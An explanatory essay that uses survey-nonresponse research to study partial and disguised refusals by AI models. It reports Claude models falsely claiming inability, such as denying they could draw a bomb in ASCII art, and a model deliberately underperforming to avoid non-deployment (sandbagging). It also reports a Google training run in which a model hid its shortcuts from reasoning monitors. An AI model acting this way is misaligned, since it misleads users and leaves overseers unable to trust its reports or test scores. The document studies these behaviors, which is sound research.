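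A false "no" to a filter question works much like a false "I can't". Each implies that the respondent or model has nothing to give, and each ends the matter. The respondent answers the question about coats falsely just to save effort, not to protect a secret or because they object to the question.

Bach and colleagues tested whether people who were reluctant to take part also misreported the most. They estimated how likely each person had been to respond, then compared the least likely quarter of respondents with the most likely quarter. The effect of the format was not significantly larger in the reluctant group in any of the four data sets, so general unwillingness was a poor guide to who would give false answers. Nobody has shown that the same holds for models, but a developer shouldn't assume that a model that rarely refuses openly also rarely refuses in disguise.

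No single "no" in these surveys looked suspicious. The researchers detected the false ones by randomly assigning the formats, and confirmed them with records that didn't depend on respondents' answers.

### Estimating false answers without identifying anyone

Often there are no records to check, especially when a question concerns something illegal or embarrassing. In 1965 Stanley Warner proposed randomized response, a method that lets people answer such questions without revealing anything about themselves. *Honest Answers to Embarrassing Questions* (Clark and Desharnais, 1998) builds on a version in which each person privately flips a coin and is told to answer truthfully on heads and to say "yes" on tails, whatever the truth is.

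A "yes" then doesn't show whether that person's truthful answer is yes, because the coin may simply have come up tails. The researcher can still estimate the overall rate. If 55% of people say yes, about 50% did so because of the coin. The other 5% answered truthfully after flipping heads. Since only half the sample flipped heads, about 10% of the whole sample would truthfully say yes.

This works only if people follow the coin flip. Someone who has never taken drugs may flip tails and still refuse to say yes to a question about drug use. Clark and Desharnais call this cheating and distinguish it from lying, since the "no" may be true. In a 1982 study, Edgell and colleagues fixed the outcomes of the randomizing device in advance, and 25% of respondents said no when the outcome required a yes.

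To estimate the number of cheaters, Clark and Desharnais divide people into three groups. Let *a* be the share who would honestly say yes, *b* the share who would honestly say no, and *c* the share who say no whatever the device shows. The three shares add up to 1. Let *p* be the probability that the device tells someone to say yes. People in the first group say yes either way, people in the second say yes only when the device tells them to, and people in the third never do. Therefore

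P(yes) = *a* + *bp*.

A single survey gives one such equation with two unknowns, which isn't enough to find either of them. The solution is to split the sample at random and give each half a device with a different value of *p*. Suppose the device forces a "yes" 25% of the time in one half and 75% of the time in the other, and that 32.5% and 67.5% of people say yes:

0.325 = *a* + 0.25*b*

0.675 = *a* + 0.75*b*

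Subtracting the first equation from the second gives 0.35 = 0.5*b*, so *b* is 0.70. Putting that back into either equation gives *a* = 0.15, which leaves *c* = 0.15. In this example, 15% of people said no regardless of their instructions.

If a researcher assumed that everyone obeyed, the first half of the same sample would imply that 10% of people had done the embarrassing thing, and the second half would imply an impossible −30%. This contradiction is a sign that some people are ignoring the device.

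The calculation doesn't identify the cheaters or show whether they have done the thing in question. The share of the population that has done it could be anywhere from 15%, if none of the cheaters have, to 30%, if all of them have.

Clark and Desharnais tried the method on a simulated survey of 1,000 people, of whom 9.9% were cheaters. The method estimated 8.9%, and a significance test correctly rejected the hypothesis that nobody was cheating. With that sample size and these two values of *p*, the test would detect a cheating rate of 10% more than nine times in ten. The test needs a larger sample if the two values are closer together. The model also assumes that hardly anyone says yes to everything, and that people are equally likely to cheat in both halves of the sample. The second assumption could fail if a device that nearly always requires a "yes" makes more people unwilling to follow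 the instructions.

The method has no direct use here, because a developer doesn't need to protect a model's privacy and can see which instructions it disobeyed. But it does show that researchers can estimate how many answers are false without knowing which ones. By comparing groups of responses, a developer might likewise learn that about 15 in 100 claims of inability are false, but still not know whether the model could have read the daughter's photo.

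### Claude models that denied being able to draw a bomb

Anthropic compared responses in this way using requests for ASCII art, pictures made of typed characters. Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 model, could draw these. The researchers asked only whether it was "physically" able to draw a particular thing, telling it to leave morality aside and that it didn't have to do the drawing.

The model said yes to drawing a cat, a mango and a person skiing with characters. For a bomb, death and tear gas, it replied that it could not draw with characters at all. It could draw a cute puppy with its tongue out, but not a demonic, half-starved zombie puppy.

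The examples in the post are selected. The researchers tried various pairs of pleasant and unpleasant subjects, and about three quarters produced this switch from "can" to "can't". They found no pair in which the model said it could draw the unpleasant subject but not the pleasant one. Selecting pairs where the answers differed doesn't explain why they all differed in the same direction. If the direction were random, the chance that all five pairs of drawings in the post would go the expected way would be 1 in 32.

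Their second test gave a more ambiguous result. Claude 3.5 Haiku had no internet access, but when the researchers told it to search the code-sharing site GitHub for projects about "delicious fish", it produced a list. For "rotten fish", it apologized and said it couldn't search GitHub in real time. It also "searched" for the life cycle of maggots but not for maggots "chowing down". Anthropic says the model chose an interpretation of "search" that justified trying less hard, which wasn't exactly lying.

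The refusal to search was the more accurate response, because the model couldn't search. The list about delicious fish was more misleading, since it came from the model's memory but looked like search results. Yet the refusal also hid that the model could have written the same kind of list about rotten fish from memory. A coder who checks only whether "I can't search" is true would miss this.

The third example is a single incident. A tester had spent hours watching an early version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet use a computer, including to browse Wikipedia. When the tester asked a fresh copy of the model to find photos of them online, it said that it couldn't access the internet. The tester then asked what would happen if it clicked on the Firefox browser. The model offered to show them, but clicked on the text editor next to it instead.

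A trained denial best explains the results of the drawing test. A model that was merely misinformed about ASCII art should also have denied being able to draw a mango. But confusion may have played a part. In its reply about drawing two friends, the model said that it could make ASCII art and then, a few sentences later, that it couldn't. The researchers suspect that the word "physically" left the model unsure of its abilities, and that the subject of the drawing then determined its answer. The test doesn't show that the model had accurate information about its ability when it denied having it.

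Anthropic makes no strong claim about how often Claude models do this or why, and describes its comparisons with human behavior as purely illustrative. Its main point is that researchers can already observe and study this kind of behavior. The problem already varied by model when the post appeared. Claude 3.5 Sonnet didn't deny being able to draw, and Claude 3.5 Haiku rarely did. All of these models are now old, so the results are weak evidence of how often current models falsely claim inability.

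### The case against reading intent into these results

Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, object to much of the research on whether models secretly pursue goals of their own. They compare it to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" when she saw a swan. Stories like this convinced many researchers, until Herbert Terrace recorded every session with another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs they hoped to see.

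Summerfield and colleagues see similar faults in the AI research. They argue that researchers rely on striking anecdotes, often lack hypotheses and control conditions, have no clear theory of what would count as evidence, and describe models as if they had beliefs and desires. They illustrate the weakness of anecdotes with a tennis player who calls an opponent's good serve out. The player may be cheating or may have misjudged the ball, and only a pattern of such calls can show which.

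One of Summerfield and colleagues' examples is sandbagging, or deliberately performing below one's ability. In the study they credit with introducing the term, researchers instructed a model to give wrong answers to questions about dangerous topics. It did so, though it answered the same questions correctly without the instruction. Summerfield and colleagues reply that this may show only that models follow instructions.

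Another study they describe gave a model the goal of advancing mathematics and told it that its developer wouldn't deploy it if it got more than half of the test questions right. The model did worse than it did without this information, and wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform. This is stronger evidence because nobody had told the model to fail, although the researchers had supplied both the goal and the threat to it. The two studies show that models can sandbag, but not how often they would do it in ordinary use.

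The criticisms in *Lessons from a Chimp* are a good way to judge the drawing test, which the paper doesn't discuss. The test has a rough control condition, because each unpleasant subject has a pleasant counterpart. However, the post doesn't report how many pairs the researchers tried, and the pairs differ in more than pleasantness. Death and tear gas are harder to draw than a cat or a mango, though a bomb is easy and a person skiing isn't. The post also refers to the model's "feelings", though in quotation marks, and to subjects it would "prefer not to discuss". The click on the wrong icon is the kind of anecdote that Summerfield and colleagues warn about, and it could have been accidental.

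These objections weaken the claim that Claude knowingly hid an ability. They matter much less to the claim that it gave users a false reason, which depends on what the model could do and what it said. Claude 3 Sonnet could draw pictures with text characters but said it couldn't. Someone who wanted a picture of a bomb for a comic strip would have been left with a false belief about the model, whatever caused the denial.

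Developers still need better measurements to tell whether false claims of inability make up one refusal in ten or one in ten thousand, because they can't estimate that rate from a handful of selected pairs.

### Rules that require a model to say it is holding back

Anthropic's 2026 constitution for Claude, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, allows Claude to help with only part of a task, but Claude must be open about not helping fully. The constitution treats it as a form of dishonesty to give a deliberately weakened response while implying that it's the best Claude can do. Claude doesn't have to give its reasons for declining.

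This is a sensible minimum. A model can follow the rule without explaining itself by saying "I've listed three interactions, but I'm not going to grade them." Saying "Nobody could grade these from a list" breaks the rule, even though it sounds more helpful because it seems to give a reason.

OpenAI's comparable document, the *Model Spec*, covers this with a general honesty rule. Its 2025 versions say that by default a model shouldn't mislead users, either by making intentionally false statements or by deliberately withholding information that would materially change their understanding of the truth. A false "I can't" breaks the first part of this rule. A silently weakened answer may break the second, depending on whether the omission was deliberate and how much it mattered to the user. Anthropic's rule is easier to apply to partial refusals because it addresses them directly.

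Both rules describe what the developers want, which training may not produce. The reward for safe completions, for example, doesn't require a model to mention what it left out. The rules also refer to intention, which is hard to establish. An evaluator can more easily check whether a response discloses any omissions.

### A penalty that taught a model to mention less

Training can also discourage openness by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty meant to stop a model from taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to its written reasoning as well. The model then openly discussed 61% fewer shortcuts, while the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The drop in discussed shortcuts would have looked like an improvement to anyone monitoring the reasoning.

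Google cites this as an example of why it doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. The penalty made the reasoning a worse record of what the model did. People in the interleafed surveys reacted to a similar incentive, since a false "no" let them skip the questions that followed each honest "yes".

Google's result comes from a single training run that went wrong, and it concerns shortcuts rather than claims of inability, but it suggests how a false "I can't" might arise. Suppose raters mark down "I won't help with that" because it sounds rude, and let "I'm not able to do that" pass because they can't tell whether it's true. Training would then favor the second answer, even if nobody wanted the model to mislead users. A developer could avoid this by checking claims of inability before rewarding them.

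According to the same report, Gemini 4 Argon, a current model, didn't sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it to, though in rare cases it tried to game its grading during training. Neither finding shows how often the model says it can't do something it could do.

### Low scores and false reasons

Anthropic gives three reasons why this behavior matters for alignment. One is that studying it gives a fuller picture of how models act as if they had preferences. Another is that developers use tests of dangerous abilities to decide what safeguards a model needs. Suppose a developer adds strict safeguards to any model that can answer 60 of 100 questions about making biological weapons. A model that can answer 60 but deliberately gets 20 of those wrong will score 40, and the developer will release it with too little protection.

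A high score is good evidence that a model has an ability, if the model hadn't seen the answers beforehand, but a low score may mean that it lacks the ability, gave up early, or held back. Developers can remove one cause of low scores by testing a version of the model that wasn't trained to refuse harmful requests. Anthropic says that this gives more accurate results, but that even these versions often behave differently if they detect that they are being tested.

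Anthropic also points out that developers hope to check models by reading their explanations. Claude 3 Sonnet said that it couldn't draw a bomb because it couldn't make pictures from text characters, which was clear and plausible but false. A developer who believed this might have spent weeks teaching the model to draw instead of fixing how it responded to unpleasant subjects.

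## Is partial refusal one behavior or several?

Suppose a developer retrains a model until it stops falsely claiming that it can't do things. If every partial refusal comes from one general tendency to hold back, the model should now also evade fewer questions and leave fewer pairs of medicines unchecked. If evasion and low effort have separate causes, they may stay as common as before, or even become more common because the model can no longer withhold help by claiming it is unable to give it.

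Partial refusal counts as one behavior if a single underlying tendency makes caution, evasion, low effort and disguised noncompliance rise and fall together. Survey researchers have asked much the same question about people. The same respondents may skip questions, say "don't know" and tick the middle box, or different people may do these things on different questions.

### The one-factor test

The psychologist Charles Spearman developed a test for this in the early twentieth century to find out whether one general ability explained why pupils who did well in one subject tended to do well in others. The test requires at least four measures.

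Imagine that researchers score a large number of models on how often each one shows each form of partial refusal. Every form has a loading, a number between −1 and 1 for how strongly it reflects the shared tendency. If that tendency is the only reason two forms go together, the correlation between them is the product of their loadings. With loadings of 0.8 for caution, 0.7 for evasion, 0.6 for low effort and 0.5 for disguised noncompliance, the correlations would be:

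| | Evasion | Low effort | Disguised noncompliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caution | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Evasion | | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Low effort | | | 0.30 |

Four forms can be split into two pairs in three ways. For each split, the researcher multiplies the two correlations, numbering the forms in the order above:

*r*<sub>12</sub> × *r*<sub>34</sub> = 0.56 × 0.30 = 0.168

*r*<sub>13</sub> × *r*<sub>24</sub> = 0.48 × 0.35 = 0.168

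*r*<sub>14</sub> × *r*<sub>23</sub> = 0.40 × 0.42 = 0.168

The products are equal because each contains all four loadings exactly once. In real data they would never be perfectly equal, but large differences between them are evidence against a single tendency.

Suppose that caution and evasion correlate at 0.56, low effort and disguised noncompliance at 0.50, and every other pair at 0.10. The four behaviors can be split into two pairs in three ways, and multiplying the two correlations in each split gives 0.28, 0.01 and 0.01, which points to two factors. One might be a reaction to sensitive topics, which leads some models to withhold openly and others to answer vaguely. The other might be a reaction to long tasks, where a model stops early and then reports having finished.

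To show one behavior in the sense used here, all the correlations must be positive and the products must be equal. Equal products alone aren't enough because they can also occur when some loadings are negative, in which case a model that shows more of one form shows less of another.

Behaviors with a single cause can also fail the test. Suppose several models are equally reluctant to discuss medicines, but some developers rewarded explanations and others penalized disclaimers. Models from the first group will be mostly cautious, and models from the second mostly evasive. Each omission is either cautious or evasive, so the two behaviors would be negatively correlated across these models even though both come from the same reluctance.

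The researcher also has to decide whether to correlate the behaviors across models or across requests. The first shows whether models that evade a lot also skimp on work, and the second shows whether requests that draw evasion also draw low effort. The results can differ. For example, questions about rent control may draw evasion from every model and requests for lists of 28 pairs may draw low effort from every model, while one badly trained model does more of both. Olson, Smyth and Ganshert (2018) found that, in people, most of the variation in six answering behaviors was associated with the questions rather than the respondents. If the same is true of models, a ranking of models by evasiveness will depend heavily on which questions the evaluator picked.

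### From skipped questions to skipped surveys

One argument for a single tendency in people links skipping survey questions to refusing the survey altogether. Yan and Curtin (2010), in *The Relation Between Unit Nonresponse and Item Nonresponse*, take what they call a response continuum perspective, in which people range from those who answer everything, through those who skip some questions (item nonresponse), to those who refuse the whole survey (unit nonresponse). Respondents may also move along the continuum over time, according to *Item, Questionnaire and Unit Nonresponse in the German SOEP*, a study of a long-running household panel.

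If the continuum exists, skipping questions should predict dropping out. Loosveldt and colleagues found this in a Belgian election study, where people who left difficult questions unanswered in the first round were more likely to refuse the second.

Dixon, in *The Effects of Item and Unit Nonresponse*, found the same in the US Current Population Survey, which interviews each household eight times over 16 months. People who refused to state their family income in the first month had about three times the odds of refusing a later interview, and those who refused to say whether they were US citizens had nearly seven times the odds.

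Refusals to answer the six questions Dixon studied fell into two clusters. The first covered family income, age and, for people without work, whether they wanted a job. The second covered national origin, military service and citizenship. After Dixon accounted for the other cluster, each still helped predict later refusal, but only the first was still clearly related to a lower chance of being unemployed. Dixon suggests that some people had privacy concerns and skipped what seemed irrelevant to a survey about work, while others were willing to take part but not to discuss money. A general reluctance could therefore exist alongside at least two more specific ones. The link to later refusal may look stronger than it is, because Dixon chose these six questions from 33 partly for their relationship to later refusal.

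The German evidence is mixed. Schräpler found that, as expected, people who refused to state their gross income in the first twelve years of the German panel were slightly more likely to miss the next round. But *The interaction between unit and item nonresponse*, using the same panel, found no evidence for a continuum and proposed that people who skip questions may instead be more likely to stay. This is plausible, since someone who feels free to skip an awkward question has less reason to quit the survey. Safe-completion training similarly replaces some of a model's full refusals with partial ones.

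Some statistical methods assume the continuum. In *Dealing with non-ignorable nonresponse in survey sampling*, Matei and Ranalli assume that the same factors drive both kinds of response, and they use a hidden "will to respond" to estimate how likely each person was to answer. Such a method can be useful where this assumption holds, but it isn't evidence for the assumption.

### A general response style

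Other research looks for a single tendency behind response styles. These are habits of answering that don't depend on a question's content, such as choosing the ends of the scale, choosing the middle, or agreeing with everything.

He and Van de Vijver (2013), in *A general response style factor*, measured four response styles in 1,664 people in the Netherlands, about two thirds of whom were first- or second-generation immigrants. A single factor linked all four styles. Extreme and socially desirable answers loaded positively on it, while middle answers and agreement loaded negatively. They interpret the factor as a communication filter, but also conclude that each style keeps some meaning of its own.

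People who score high on this factor give more extreme answers but fewer middle ones, so the factor doesn't measure a general tendency to answer badly. A comparable factor in models might separate those that state their limits openly from those that gloss over them. Caution and evasion would then be related, but they wouldn't increase together.

In *Response styles in factual items*, He and van de Vijver (2016) later tested whether a general style appears even in answers to questions of fact, such as how often people read a newspaper. They analyzed answers from 152,514 people in 22 countries. They measured agreement on yes-or-no questions, and extreme and middle answers on separate sets of 15 questions so that choosing one didn't automatically rule out the other. One component explained 51% of the variation in the three styles.

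That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because the first component would explain a third of the variation even if the three measures had nothing in common. The average correlations were modest, at −0.36 between extreme and middle answers, −0.15 between extreme answers and agreement, and 0.10 between middle answers and agreement. The one-factor test can't be applied, because three measures give no products to compare. If a single tendency did produce those correlations, its loadings would be about 0.73 for extreme answers, −0.49 for middle answers and −0.20 for agreement, and it would explain only about 4% of the variation in agreement.

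Part of the pattern may come from truthful answers rather than a response style. The questions covered skills people used at work and at home, and their education and cultural activities. Someone in a manual job might truthfully answer "never" to most questions about office tasks and "no" to most questions about courses, and would then score high on extreme answers and low on agreement. This explanation also fits the finding that less educated people scored higher on the general factor. However, countries with more extreme answers to these questions also tended to have more extreme answers in an earlier survey that asked mainly about attitudes, which is evidence against this explanation. The correlation was 0.51 across 21 countries.

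### Different sources of "don't know" and refusal

Silber, Roßmann and colleagues (2021), in *The effects of question, respondent and interviewer characteristics*, conclude that "don't know" answers (DKs) and item refusals are substantially different and arise from distinguishable disruptions of the answering process. If both came from the same reluctance, the same circumstances should produce both. But in face-to-face interviews from the 2013 German election study, question and respondent characteristics affected both kinds of missing answer, while interviewer characteristics affected only DKs.

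The interviewer result makes sense if interviewers can change a DK more easily than a refusal. An interviewer can accept "I don't know" or wait for more, and respondents may quickly learn which the interviewer will do. Waiting is less likely to change "I'd rather not say." But finding an effect on DKs and none on refusals doesn't show that the two effects differ. If refusals were much rarer than DKs, a similar effect on them would have been harder to detect.

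A "don't know" answer can also have several causes. Feick's *Latent Class Analysis of Survey Questions That Include Don't Know Responses* (1989) develops statistical models that allow for four. The respondent may have no attitude, may be equivocating, may hold a view too close to the line between "yes" and "no" for either to fit, or may have misunderstood the question.

Latent class analysis is a method for finding hidden groups that would explain which answers occur together. In an invented example, 10% of people have no views on a subject and say "don't know" to 80% of the questions about it. The other 90% have views and say it to 5% of the questions. On any one question, 12.5% of people will say "don't know". If everyone had the same 12.5% chance each time, about 1.6% would say it to both of two questions. With the two groups, 6.6% will, and that excess shows that the population is mixed.

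The repetition also helps classify people. Someone who says "don't know" to one question has a 64% chance of belonging to the group without views, but someone who says it to both has a 97% chance. A developer could similarly look at several of a model's responses on one subject instead of trying to interpret a single vague one.

Feick applied the models to a mail survey in the Pittsburgh area about trade-offs between the environment and the economy. One model fitted very well. It had a separate class for "don't know" answers, and it placed people with real attitudes on a scale where accepting a strong position generally implies accepting the weaker ones. This supports the idea that some people who say "don't know" form a distinct group rather than belonging in the middle of the scale. The good fit doesn't establish that all four origins were present in Pittsburgh, because other models might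 also fit well.

### Eight behaviors in ten surveys

A stronger test follows the same people through many surveys. *Is undesirable answer behaviour consistent across surveys?* (Bais, Schouten and Toepoel, 2022) used ten surveys that a Dutch online panel completed between June 2012 and December 2013. The surveys contained 2,074 questions on subjects from health to politics. About 6,700 people took part, and each completed between seven and eight surveys on average.

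The researchers counted eight behaviors that may lower the quality of answers and compared them across six age groups and six education groups. They used an adapted version of Cliff's delta, which is roughly the chance that a random member of a group shows more of a behavior than a random person outside it, minus the chance of the reverse. It runs from −1 to 1, and they treated an absolute value of at least 0.11 as a real difference. The table gives the results for the least and most educated groups, with all ten surveys combined.

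| Behavior | Primary school only | University |
|---|---|---|
| Saying "don't know" | 0.20 | −0.21 |
| Choosing the neutral option | 0.14 | −0.18 |
| Agreeing | −0.13 | 0.22 |
| Choosing one of the first two options | −0.21 | 0.19 |
| Giving identical answers to a set of questions | −0.14 | 0.12 |
| Choosing the most extreme options | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Giving the socially desirable answer | −0.13 | 0.14 |
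| Saying "won't tell" | 0.08 | −0.13 |

The first six are supposed signs of satisficing. If education reduced a single tendency to take shortcuts, university graduates would show less of all six. They less often said "don't know" or chose the neutral option, but they more often agreed, picked early options, and gave identical answers.

A single tendency would not easily explain these opposite signs, but they may reflect how the behaviors were measured more than how people differ. The researchers counted every answer on the agreeing side of a scale as agreement, including "somewhat agree", and had no way to check which answers were true. Graduates may have sincerely agreed with more of the statements. Bais and colleagues acknowledge this problem and call a behavior only potentially undesirable. They reasoned that a behavior a group showed repeatedly across surveys was more likely to be a habit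 than an honest response to particular questions.

Across 96 combinations of a group and a behavior, no group differed from the others in the same direction in all or nearly all of the surveys that measured the behavior. The group did so in more than half of the surveys in only seven combinations, and never in more than three quarters. Many groups showed more of a behavior in one survey and less of it in another. People aged 15 to 24 were much more likely than others to say "don't know" in the survey on income (0.46), but hardly differed in the one on religion (0.05). Many teenagers presumably know little about pensions or investments, so their "don't know" answers may have been accurate.

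*Is undesirable answer behaviour consistent across surveys?* concludes that these behaviors may depend more on the survey and its questions than on the respondent's cognitive ability, for which it used age and education as stand-ins. However, it tests groups rather than individuals. If one graduate agreed with everything in all ten surveys and another never did, the group average would hide both habits.

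In an earlier study by the same team, *Investigating Response Patterns across Surveys*, Bais, Schouten and Toepoel (2020) estimated how much of the variation in each behavior came from stable differences between people. They found signs of consistency for answering quickly, for answering slowly, and above all for saying "won't tell". People who consistently answer quickly aren't necessarily careless, and the long response times for "don't know" showed that slow answers aren't a reliable sign of care either. The result for "won't tell" fits Dixon's finding that people who refuse questions tend to refuse again. The tendency to refuse openly seems to be partly a stable trait, but the evidence for a similar trait behind "don't know" is weaker.

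The evidence favors the view that people have several separate tendencies to evade questions, perhaps with a weak general tendency behind some of them. Bach and colleagues' work on filter questions also supports this view, because people who were reluctant to take part were not clearly more likely to give a false "no".

### "Cannot" and "should not" in model refusals

Researchers usually classify model refusals by reason. *Cannot or Should Not?* (von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues, 2024) sorts refusals from public data sets, mostly of the kind developers use to train models, into 16 categories under two headings. "Should not" covers refusals based on a rule, such as one about privacy, illegal acts or sexual content. "Cannot" covers refusals based on a limit, such as a missing skill, missing information or the inability to produce an image. The paper's definition of refusal includes responses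 that decline only part of a request.

The two headings roughly match the two grounds for caution, possible harm and uncertainty. Disguised noncompliance spans both because the model often presents a "should not" as a "cannot". Evasion and low effort don't clearly fit either heading if the model doesn't indicate that it is declining.

The researchers could not make the categories both mutually exclusive and intuitive. For example, if a user asks a text-only model for a graphic picture, the model's inability to produce images and the graphic content are each sufficient reason to decline. They also dropped a planned category for ethical considerations because so many responses mentioned ethics alongside some other reason.

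Four annotators independently labeled 501 of the refusals. At least three of them agreed on a label in more than 70% of cases, but all four gave the same single label in only 27%. In about a tenth of cases, they used four or more different labels. Many responses gave no explicit reason for refusing, so the annotators had to infer one from the request. The researchers had chosen unusual refusals to test the categories, so agreement would probably be higher on a random sample.

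This taxonomy shows that people can distinguish between stated reasons for refusing. It can't show that models have separate mechanisms for "cannot" and "should not", because the annotators sorted responses by their text alone. A model that had learned a single habit of declining could attach whichever reason suited the topic, and its responses would still fill all 16 categories. Several mechanisms could also produce the same "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that."

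### Directions inside a model

Besides reading a model's answers, researchers can examine its activations, the lists of numbers it computes at each layer while processing a request. They often look for a *direction*, a pattern in those numbers that becomes stronger or weaker with some property of the text. If strengthening the pattern also changes what the model does, the pattern helps cause that behavior.

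In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models and reported that each had a single direction in its activations that mediates refusal. They found it by comparing the model's average activations for harmful and harmless requests. Strengthening it made models refuse even harmless requests. This looked like good evidence that refusal is one behavior, at least when models openly refuse harmful requests.

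In a later study, *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) found several directions that influence refusal independently of one another, as well as whole regions of directions that influence it. The earlier method produced only one partly because it subtracted one average from another, which always yields a single direction.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) draw a different distinction in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, between judging a request harmful and refusing it. When they strengthened a model's harmfulness direction, it treated harmless requests as harmful. When they strengthened its refusal direction, it tended to refuse without changing its assessment of whether the request was harmful. A refusal is therefore not reliable evidence that the model judged the request harmful. A model can also hold information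 about a request that its response doesn't reflect. This is one of the conditions for knowingly disguised noncompliance, which the study didn't test for.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, the 2026 study whose annotators struggled with partial help, compares eleven categories of refusal and other noncompliance, including unsafe requests, incomplete requests and requests that the model can't support. Each category had its own direction, but strengthening any of these directions had nearly the same effect on how often the model refused. The choice of direction mainly changed how it refused.

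One reading is that different kinds of request feed into a shared mechanism for declining. But distinct directions don't prove distinct causes. Requests about weapons and requests with a missing attachment differ in subject and vocabulary, so their activations would differ even if the model used the same mechanism to decline both. The shared effect is also uncertain, because pushing a model hard in many directions might make it produce a familiar refusal.

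All this research concerns responses that visibly decline or fail to comply, mostly in open models much smaller than the leading ones. It doesn't show whether a refusal direction is involved when a model gives a half-finished list of drug interactions. If none is, that would be good evidence that low effort is a separate behavior from refusal.

### One surface form with several causes

A single tendency is the simplest explanation for the different kinds of partial refusal, but it has the weakest support. In people, the response continuum appears in some panels but not others, and a general response style doesn't explain much of each habit. In models, a shared mechanism may produce open refusals, but nobody has linked it to evasion or low effort.

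The survey evidence fits several separate tendencies better than a single one, since "don't know" answers and refusals have partly different predictors and groups don't behave consistently from one survey to the next. Partial refusals by models also have several plausible causes, including grading that rewards only accuracy, safety training, and graders that check only part of the work. These can affect different requests and act at different stages of training, so there is little reason to expect them to vary together.

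The most convincing answer is that the causes are separate but can produce the same visible response. The list of three drug interactions is an example, and so is the middle box on a survey scale. "Partial refusal", like "cough", is therefore a useful name for something a reader can see, but not for one underlying condition. The causes can also combine. A model might cut a medical list short because it is long, then describe the gap as a safety measure because the topic is medical.

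The four forms of partial refusal are defined by different criteria, so they can't be treated as four separate causes. Low effort is a cause, evasion is defined by what the response conceals, and caution and disguised noncompliance are defined by both a reason for withholding and how truthfully the model presents it. A correlation between low effort and evasion could therefore mean that they share a cause, or only that models often fail to mention unfinished work.

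The evidence for this conclusion about models is indirect, because the studies that would test it are missing. One of them would measure all the forms in the same models on the same requests. Existing tests mostly cover one form at a time. *AbstentionBench* covers abstaining, *LIFEBench* covers length, and the SemEval competition covered evasion by politicians rather than models. Even a combined test would need many models. With 20 models, an observed correlation of 0.30 is compatible with a true value from about −0.16 to 0.66. Models from one developer also share data and training methods, so 20 models count as fewer than 20 independent cases.

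Changing one form on purpose and measuring the effect on the others would be more informative. Google did this by accident when a misplaced penalty made a model discuss fewer shortcuts openly and take more without mentioning them. That looks more like one behavior replacing another than a general tendency weakening, but it was one training run and concerned only shortcuts. To test this deliberately, researchers could train one copy of a model to stop falsely claiming it can't do things, leave another copy unchanged, and compare how often each is cautious, evades, stops early or simply does what the user asked.

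## Tests that separate the causes of an incomplete answer

Anyone who receives a list of three drug interactions can change the request and ask again to investigate why the model stopped there, though few people could retrain the model to find out. Survey researchers also varied their questions. They moved the follow-up questions to detect false "no" answers, and asked about a law that didn't exist to detect opinions with no knowledge behind them.

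Tests like these are useful because the same text can have several causes. Models often explain their answers, but *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) gives a reason to doubt that these explanations can replace tests. It examines 44 responses in which models said "I don't know" under different penalties for wrong answers. When the penalty was low, most responses suggested that the model could solve the problem with more time. When it was high, they more often described the problem as truly difficult. The explanations also looked much the same whether or not models could often answer the question under a lower penalty. The sample is small, but a stated reason that changes with the scoring is weak evidence of the cause.

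The same change should have different effects depending on why an answer was incomplete. If the model stopped because the list was long, more time should help. If it stopped because the list was about medicines, it should give a fuller answer for a list of vegetables. But causes and results don't match one to one. A model that avoids medical topics and a model that knows little about medicines would both do better on vegetables. A single test therefore rarely identifies the cause, and a developer has to look for the one that fits the results of several tests.

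If so, changing the question can help show why an answer is incomplete when the answer alone doesn't. The most serious objection is that a new question may produce a new answer instead of bringing out one the model was holding back. A user who demands a grade for all 28 pairs will probably get 28 grades, but the model may have made up half of them. Survey researchers have measured this problem in people, and their results limit how far anyone should trust the tests.

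### Six ways to change a request

The mildest change is a neutral follow-up, such as "Which pairs did you check?" Like the question Sturgis and colleagues asked people who chose the middle box, it doesn't suggest that one answer is better. A yes-or-no version is riskier because people tend to agree with any statement in a survey question, though Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, found no such tendency in five models that answered questions about legal texts.

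Braun concludes that in English the models leaned toward the word "no", whatever it meant, but the counts better fit a tendency to reject the statement. All five models rejected the statement more often when asked either "Do you agree?" or "Do you disagree?" than when given a neutral choice between two labels. With either tendency, a model might answer "no" to both "Is the list complete?" and "Is the list incomplete?" A developer should ask both questions, or ask for the names of the pairs.

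A developer can also tell the model that it may decline. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested three commercial models on true-or-false logic questions, all of which had an answer. With "Unknown" added as a third option, the models chose it 34.5% of the time and their accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points. Adding the same option to questions with four possible answers had little effect.

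Replacing "Unknown" with an irrelevant word such as "Cerulean" had nearly the same effect. Ling and colleagues argue that models may have learned to imitate abstention rather than express uncertainty. But one model wrote that it would use "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty, which is a reasonable guess at what a third option in a true-or-false test means.

The wording of the option to abstain can matter too. *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?* (2026) tested small models that interpret images. In fog with a visibility of 7.8 meters, one model abstained on 85% of questions when the option referred to an unclear image, but on only 53% when it read "I don't know". Two others responded similarly to both wordings. A fourth chose the unclear-image option on 96% of questions about clear images.

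A reworded request keeps the task but changes how it sounds. The developer might number all 28 pairs, or present the medicines as an exercise for pharmacy students. This test needs a baseline, because models also react to changes that don't alter the meaning. Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025), in *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses*, asked nine models 62 questions about values in more than 167,000 simulated interviews. Paraphrasing a question shifted the answers of every model, and typing errors shifted the answers of many. Larger models were generally steadier. A developer should therefore first try several rewordings that shouldn't affect the response, to see how much it varies anyway.

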